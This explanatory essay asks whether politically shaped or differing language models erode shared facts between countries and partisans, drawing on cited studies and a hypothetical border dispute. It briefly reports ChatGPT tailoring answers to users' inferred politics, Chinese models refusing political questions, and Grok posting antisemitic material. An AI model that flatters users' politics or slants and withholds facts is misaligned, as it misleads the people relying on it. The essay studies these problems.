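A single model could also divide a country by giving different answers to people with different politics. In an experiment described in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it eight questions on unrelated topics. ChatGPT adjusted its answers to the politics it had inferred.

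People's choice of model seems to depend heavily on which ones they can get. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts DeepSeek's market share at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. Few people use it in North America or Europe. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and it does best where American services face restrictions. Its users in Cuba and Belarus rely on a Chinese company's model rather than a domestic one.

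The Belarusian news outlet Nasha Niva reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity have similar user bases in the United States, India, Brazil, Britain and Indonesia but hardly any presence in China or Russia. Countries therefore seem to share models within a few large blocs, with no sign yet that each country will use its own. It is too early to know whether national models such as Latam-GPT and Siaivo will change this.

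Americans can choose freely among chatbots, and their choices partly follow party lines. *@Grok Is This True?* analyses about 1.67 million fact-checking requests that people on X sent to two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, in 2025. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity.

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, asked Americans to choose between two fact-checking bots, each described only by the news outlets it would consult, with no neutral option. About 89 per cent of liberals chose the left-leaning bot, which used outlets such as the Guardian. Among conservatives, 64 per cent chose the bot that used outlets such as Fox News, and more than a third chose the left-leaning one.

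### Values, facts and silence

Two models can differ about facts or about values, and they can either contradict each other or leave different things out. The Karsa dispute gives an example of each.

| | The models contradict each other | One model is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | One says the 1974 tribunal awarded Karsa to Teland; the other says it awarded Karsa to Orvia | One reports the ruling; the other never mentions it |
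| Values | One says Orvia should give the valley back; the other says Orvia should keep it | One considers what the residents want; the other never raises it |

People who disagree about values can still have a useful argument if they accept the same facts. An Orvian and a Telander who both know about the 1974 ruling can argue over whether it should still bind anyone. If only the Telander has heard of it, the Telander can fairly easily close the gap by producing the document. This is harder if the Orvian assumes the document is a forgery because a model the Orvian trusts has never mentioned the ruling.

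Differences in what models mention seem to be more common than direct contradictions. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models in 12 languages who was responsible for 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. Only 4.6 per cent of the answers gave one name as settled fact and left out the rivals. But who the models mentioned depended on the language of the question. The Russian radio pioneer Alexander Popov appeared in 85 per cent of answers in Russian but only about half of those in other languages. His Italian rival, Guglielmo Marconi, appeared in nearly all answers in every language.

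A Russian and an Italian who ask about the radio will therefore both hear of Marconi, but the Italian may not hear of Popov. The study also found this difference within single models, so it would happen even if everyone used the same one.

Political refusals are a more serious kind of omission. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, the Chinese models' refusals clustered on requests about China, so their users would tend to miss information about the same subjects.

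Models sometimes contradict each other. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post on X, they agreed 52.6 per cent of the time, and in 13.6 per cent of cases one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. Professional fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64 per cent of the time on a sample of 100 posts, so many of the claims were probably hard to judge.

He and colleagues show that a political slant need not lead bots to disagree about facts. They told one bot to reflect left-wing principles and another right-wing ones, and limited each to news outlets from its own side. The left-leaning bot still judged about 88 to 91 per cent of headlines correctly and the right-leaning one about 80 to 91 per cent, depending on the study and whether the headline was true. Both bots also had to consult a fact-checking site where possible, which probably kept their judgements close together,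 and a ministry that wanted to mislead people would leave that instruction out.

The task matters too. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) tested five models on disputed historical events in 11 kinds of task. All five rarely gave non-factual answers when asked to check a fact, but they varied much more when asked to write debate arguments or social media posts, or to correct an article. Two people may get the same answer when they ask their models what happened, but incompatible versions when they ask for a speech about it.

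The claim that people will lose common ground is mostly conjecture. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a possible future of "atomisation", in which isolated groups of people and AI systems each have their own standards of evidence. Nobody has measured such a change in a real society. To do so, researchers would have to track beliefs in several countries as people adopt different models, and separate the models' effect from that of newspapers, schools and governments.

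Experiments on individuals have had mixed results. In He and colleagues' study, a bot that wrongly called a true headline false lowered people's trust in the headline by about one point on a five-point scale. But correct verdicts also changed people's minds, even when the bot leaned towards the opposing political side. That gives some hope that people will accept a fact from a model they disagree with politically, at least if someone shows it to them.

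### How much common ground would be left

If ten countries each have a model that distorts 5 per cent of all facts, the number of facts the countries still share depends on whether the models distort the same ones.

If ten models each distort 5 per cent of facts, independently and at random, about 60 per cent of facts (0.95¹⁰) should remain intact in all ten. If the models all distort the same facts, 95 per cent remain intact. If each country distorts only facts about itself, with no overlap, half remain intact.

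| Which facts the models distort | Intact in all ten models | Intact in any two given models |
|---|---|---|
| A separate random 5% each | 60% | 90% |
| The same 5% | 95% | 95% |
| A different 5% each, with no overlap | 50% | 90% |

The right-hand column matters more for most disputes, which involve two sides rather than ten. Even with random errors, an Orvian and a Telander would share nine facts in ten.

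The audits find distortion concentrated on particular subjects, so random errors match them worst. Models from the same country come closest to all distorting the same facts. Chinese models, for example, face the same law and avoid many of the same topics. Models from different countries come closer to having no distortions in common, because each government has the most influence over text about itself. Waight and colleagues found that models' answers in the language of a country with little press freedom tend to favour that country's government.

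The share is probably far below 5 per cent, since no government cares about most facts, such as the boiling point of ethanol or last year's football scores. If ten models each distorted a separate 0.5 per cent, 95 per cent of facts would remain undistorted in all ten. The audits can't confirm this, because they were designed to cover sensitive subjects, not to sample facts in general.

A high percentage of agreement between the two models can also be misleading. Orvia and Teland may go to war over Karsa even if they agree about everything else. For them it matters whether the models agree about the ruling, the war of 1961 and who lives in the valley, which may be only a few dozen facts. The two governments have strong reasons to distort those facts in opposite directions.

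The arithmetic also measures agreement, not accuracy. If all ten models distorted the same facts in the same way, their users would agree on every fact but be wrong on 5 per cent of them. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found something like this when it tested four models on 3,000 yes-or-no items about the features of writing systems. On 172 of them, or 5.7 per cent, all four gave the same wrong answer. If the models had made mistakes independently and equally often, each would have had to be wrong about 49 per cent of the time to produce that many unanimous errors, which is hardly better than guessing. Shared gaps in the training text and differences in how hard the items were are likelier explanations.

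### Evidence that models are too alike

Some writers expect AI to bring people's views of reality closer together. Matthews argues in *Pro-social media* that language models are a "converging" medium because their developers train them on very similar text. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* suggests that a few AI systems may be restoring the shared view of reality that social media broke up. Roper (2026) reports in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* that the philosopher Dan Williams calls language models a "technocratising force" that moves influence back towards experts.

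Williams also thinks competition limits how far a company can slant a model, because an unreliable model loses users. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Williams's example is xAI's attempt to make Grok less politically correct, which led Grok to post antisemitic material until the company reversed the change. The argument is good for companies that compete for customers, but it applies much less to a ministry that can require schools to use its model, or to a country that blocks the alternatives.

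The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers and scored how close two answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of their answers compared it to a river.

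Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share sources of data, or that models may have been trained on each other's output, but they didn't test either explanation. Both are plausible, since most developers draw on Common Crawl and many use other companies' models to write or score their training examples. Distillation from the same teacher would make models alike even if their developers worked independently.

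Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity scores need a better comparison, because two answers to the same request will always have something in common. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of answer pairs expressing different ideas in reply to the same request still scored above 0.8, the original paper's main threshold. Pairs in the original data passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. Without human answers to the same requests, we can't tell whether models' answers are more alike than people's.

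The team confirmed that models produce some comparisons much more often than others. In a new test of 15 models, 80.5 per cent of the answers included the river comparison. But the rest contained many less common comparisons, and changing the prompt made the answers more varied, so the sameness may be partly a default that users can change.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, directly measured the variety of models' factual claims, which is more relevant here than the variety of their metaphors. They had 27 models write about 155 topics, split the answers into about 70 million separate claims, and grouped claims that meant the same thing. Their score is the effective number of different claims. If a model makes four claims equally often, the score is 4. If one claim accounts for 70 per cent of the total and three others for 10 per cent each, the score falls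 to about 2.6.

In most of the model families tested, newer models made more varied claims than older ones. But every model's claims were less varied than those in the top 40 pages from a Google search. On country-specific topics, the models' knowledge also matched English Wikipedia more closely than Wikipedia in the local language. People who replace web searches with a chatbot may therefore see fewer facts, including fewer local ones, whichever model they use.

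Models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on questions with three wrong options each, so two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The models agreed more often than that, and the most accurate ones had the most errors in common. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes, but users may be less likely to notice them by comparing different models' answers.

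### Why similar models can still divide people

Models can respond similarly to most requests and still differ sharply on a few. Jiang and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, and the two models' advertising copy for phone cases shared whole phrases. But in Pan and Xu's tests, a DeepSeek model often refused questions about Chinese politics that American models answered.

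An average similarity score over 100 everyday requests can't reveal whether two models contradict each other on a few facts. If they gave near-identical answers to 98 requests and opposite answers to two about Karsa, the average would hardly change. Similarity scores can even miss the contradiction in a single pair of answers, since "Karsa belongs to Orvia" and "Karsa does not belong to Orvia" use almost the same words.

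Shared web text and teacher models give language models a common style and stock of knowledge. A small amount of post-training can then change their answers on selected subjects, and developers have little reason to change anything else. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six chatbots on issues in Sweden's 2026 election. DeepSeek took positions similar to those of Claude, Gemini and Mistral on these issues, which Chinese law hardly addresses. Grok differed from the others on several statements about migration, crime and gender, which are subjects its owner cares about.

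Grokipedia fits this pattern too. Koch and Posztos (2026) found in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* that it places the biographies of the most liberal and most conservative American politicians further apart than Wikipedia does. More shaped models will therefore most likely lead to a large body of shared knowledge with a few deep disagreements.

### The case for shaping models locally

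A single global model would let a small number of American and Chinese companies decide what everyone hears. People have several good reasons to want something else, even though fear of fragmentation can make a single model sound attractive.

Language is the most practical reason to develop models locally. Brookings gives the example of ChatGPT translating "asylum" into Haitian Creole with a word that doesn't exist, a mistake that could matter a great deal to a refugee. Local developers have access to texts and speakers that a company in California may never look for.

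Large companies can catch up, though. Microsoft reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16 on South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. But Korean has plenty of text and wealthy customers, while Haitian Creole has little of either, so its speakers may wait much longer for companies to serve them. A local project also needs constant updates, and Brookings points out that Latin America's best researchers often leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Publishing good local text for every developer to use might help Haitian Creole speakers more than building a separate model.

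Another reason is democratic control, since citizens can't vote out a foreign company that changes how its chatbot describes their history, and they may lose access to the chatbot. Jaipragas (2026), in *Open or closed AI?*, warns that both the United States and China seem willing to shut other countries out of their best models, so small states shouldn't commit to either side early.

But government control isn't the same as public control. Orvia's voters might never learn what the ministry told its developers to leave out, and the Telandic minority would lose even a fair vote. The democratic case is much stronger if the model is run by an independent body, as public broadcasters are in some countries, and that body publishes its rules and the training data.

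Variety among models may also protect knowledge. As models increasingly train on text written by other models, they can lose rare facts. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether variety helps by training very small models on their own combined output for ten rounds. They divided the same amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 models. The single model predicted real Wikipedia text best for the first few rounds, but the group of four did best over all ten rounds.

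This supports having several models, though it doesn't directly support politically shaped ones. The researchers divided the text at random, so no model had a systematically false version of events. If every model in a group came from a developer who had removed the Karsa ruling, the models couldn't recover it by sharing.

Pluralistic alignment covers several ways to train one model to respect different values, so that each group doesn't need its own. The model can set out a range of reasonable answers, adopt a viewpoint that the user asks for, or give each view about as often as people hold it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines neutrality as balanced approval from people on opposing sides. In the study, 7,434 people gave 208,152 ratings of 1,600 AI answers. On average, liberals approved of every model except Grok more than conservatives did, but the study concludes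 that a model can keep the trust of people who disagree.

One such model would preserve more common ground than two partisan ones. However, approval is an unreliable measure of accuracy. Orvians and Telanders might both approve of a vague answer that avoids the tribunal and dislike an accurate one. Developers should therefore use approval to judge how a model handles values and check its facts separately. Letting people request a viewpoint also has a drawback, since they may ask only for their own.

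The case for open weights as a freedom rests on who can see and control the model rather than on what it was taught. In Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses a company's service, the company can read her questions and a government may demand them. If she runs a downloaded model on her own laptop, nobody else sees them. She also doesn't need a foreign credit card, and no company can close her account.

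But privacy doesn't make the answers reliable. Open-weight Chinese models also tend to refuse political requests about China, so an activist there who runs one privately might still be refused. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, the original Qwen model refused 23 of 27 questions about the events of 1989. It also described Taiwan as "an inalienable part of China", or in similar words, in 166 of 243 answers. A version edited to remove refusals still did so in 115. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone aren't powerful enough to run the assistants activists need.

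The police can download the same models, but that weakens the argument only a little, because a state can usually afford its own AI and a dissident can't. She can also pick a model from another country, or one that somebody has retrained, which no closed service allows. Open weights therefore protect her well against surveillance and loss of access, but less well against slant.

### Remedies, and where each would act

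Publishing training corpora and preference data wouldn't stop Orvia from shaping its model, but it would make secret shaping much harder, except where a leaning came from a teacher model. EU rules require only an outline of the training data, and a developer with something to hide won't publish the rest voluntarily. Publication is most useful as a condition of public funding, because a ministry that pays for a model can require it.

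Asking models the same factual questions would help show where they disagree. Orvian and Telandic historians might never agree on who should own Karsa, but they could probably agree on what the tribunal's judgment says. A useful test would score correct, false and missing answers separately, so that a model couldn't do well by not answering. Testers should also publish results for each question, because two models can both score 90 per cent and fail on completely different questions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) points out that similar benchmark scores don't show that models are interchangeable judges of facts, though people often assume they do.

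Whoever writes the questions gains some power over what counts as a fact. A government can use a question bank to enforce its own version of events, as China does with its official tests, so the panel would need members from rival countries. A good reference collection might be as valuable as the test. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which 15 models had trouble matching professional fact-checkers' ratings of more than 6,000 political claims, but carefully chosen evidence could help.

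Developers could also reduce contradictions between models by training them to state where authorities disagree. A model would answer that Orvia governs the Karsa valley, that a tribunal awarded it to Teland in 1974, and that Orvia rejects the ruling, instead of answering "Karsa is a province of Orvia". Both sides could accept this as an accurate description of their dispute. This is achievable, since about 60 per cent of the answers in Guey and colleagues' study already presented credit for an invention as fully contested.

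The danger is false balance. If a government disputes a well-documented massacre, a model that merely calls the event "contested" helps that government cast doubt on it. The model should say who disputes the event and how strong the evidence is, but the governments whose models most need a rule requiring this will be the hardest to persuade to adopt one.

Using several models would reduce people's reliance on their own group's model, and anyone can do it without permission. How much it helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. Suppose two models each get 10 questions out of 100 wrong. They give the same wrong answer on 6, and their other errors fall on different questions. At least one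 model is then wrong on 14 questions, so the score is 6 ÷ 14, or 43 per cent. Someone who compared their answers would see a disagreement on 8 of those questions and miss the shared errors on the other 6.

Which models people compare therefore matters more than how many. Four Chinese models might all decline to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, while comparing one Chinese and one American model would quickly reveal the gap. People who trust only their own side's model are the least likely to make that comparison. Search engines and school apps could put the same question to models from different countries and show where the answers differ. They would still need to link to original documents, because a comparison can't catch a mistake that every model makes.
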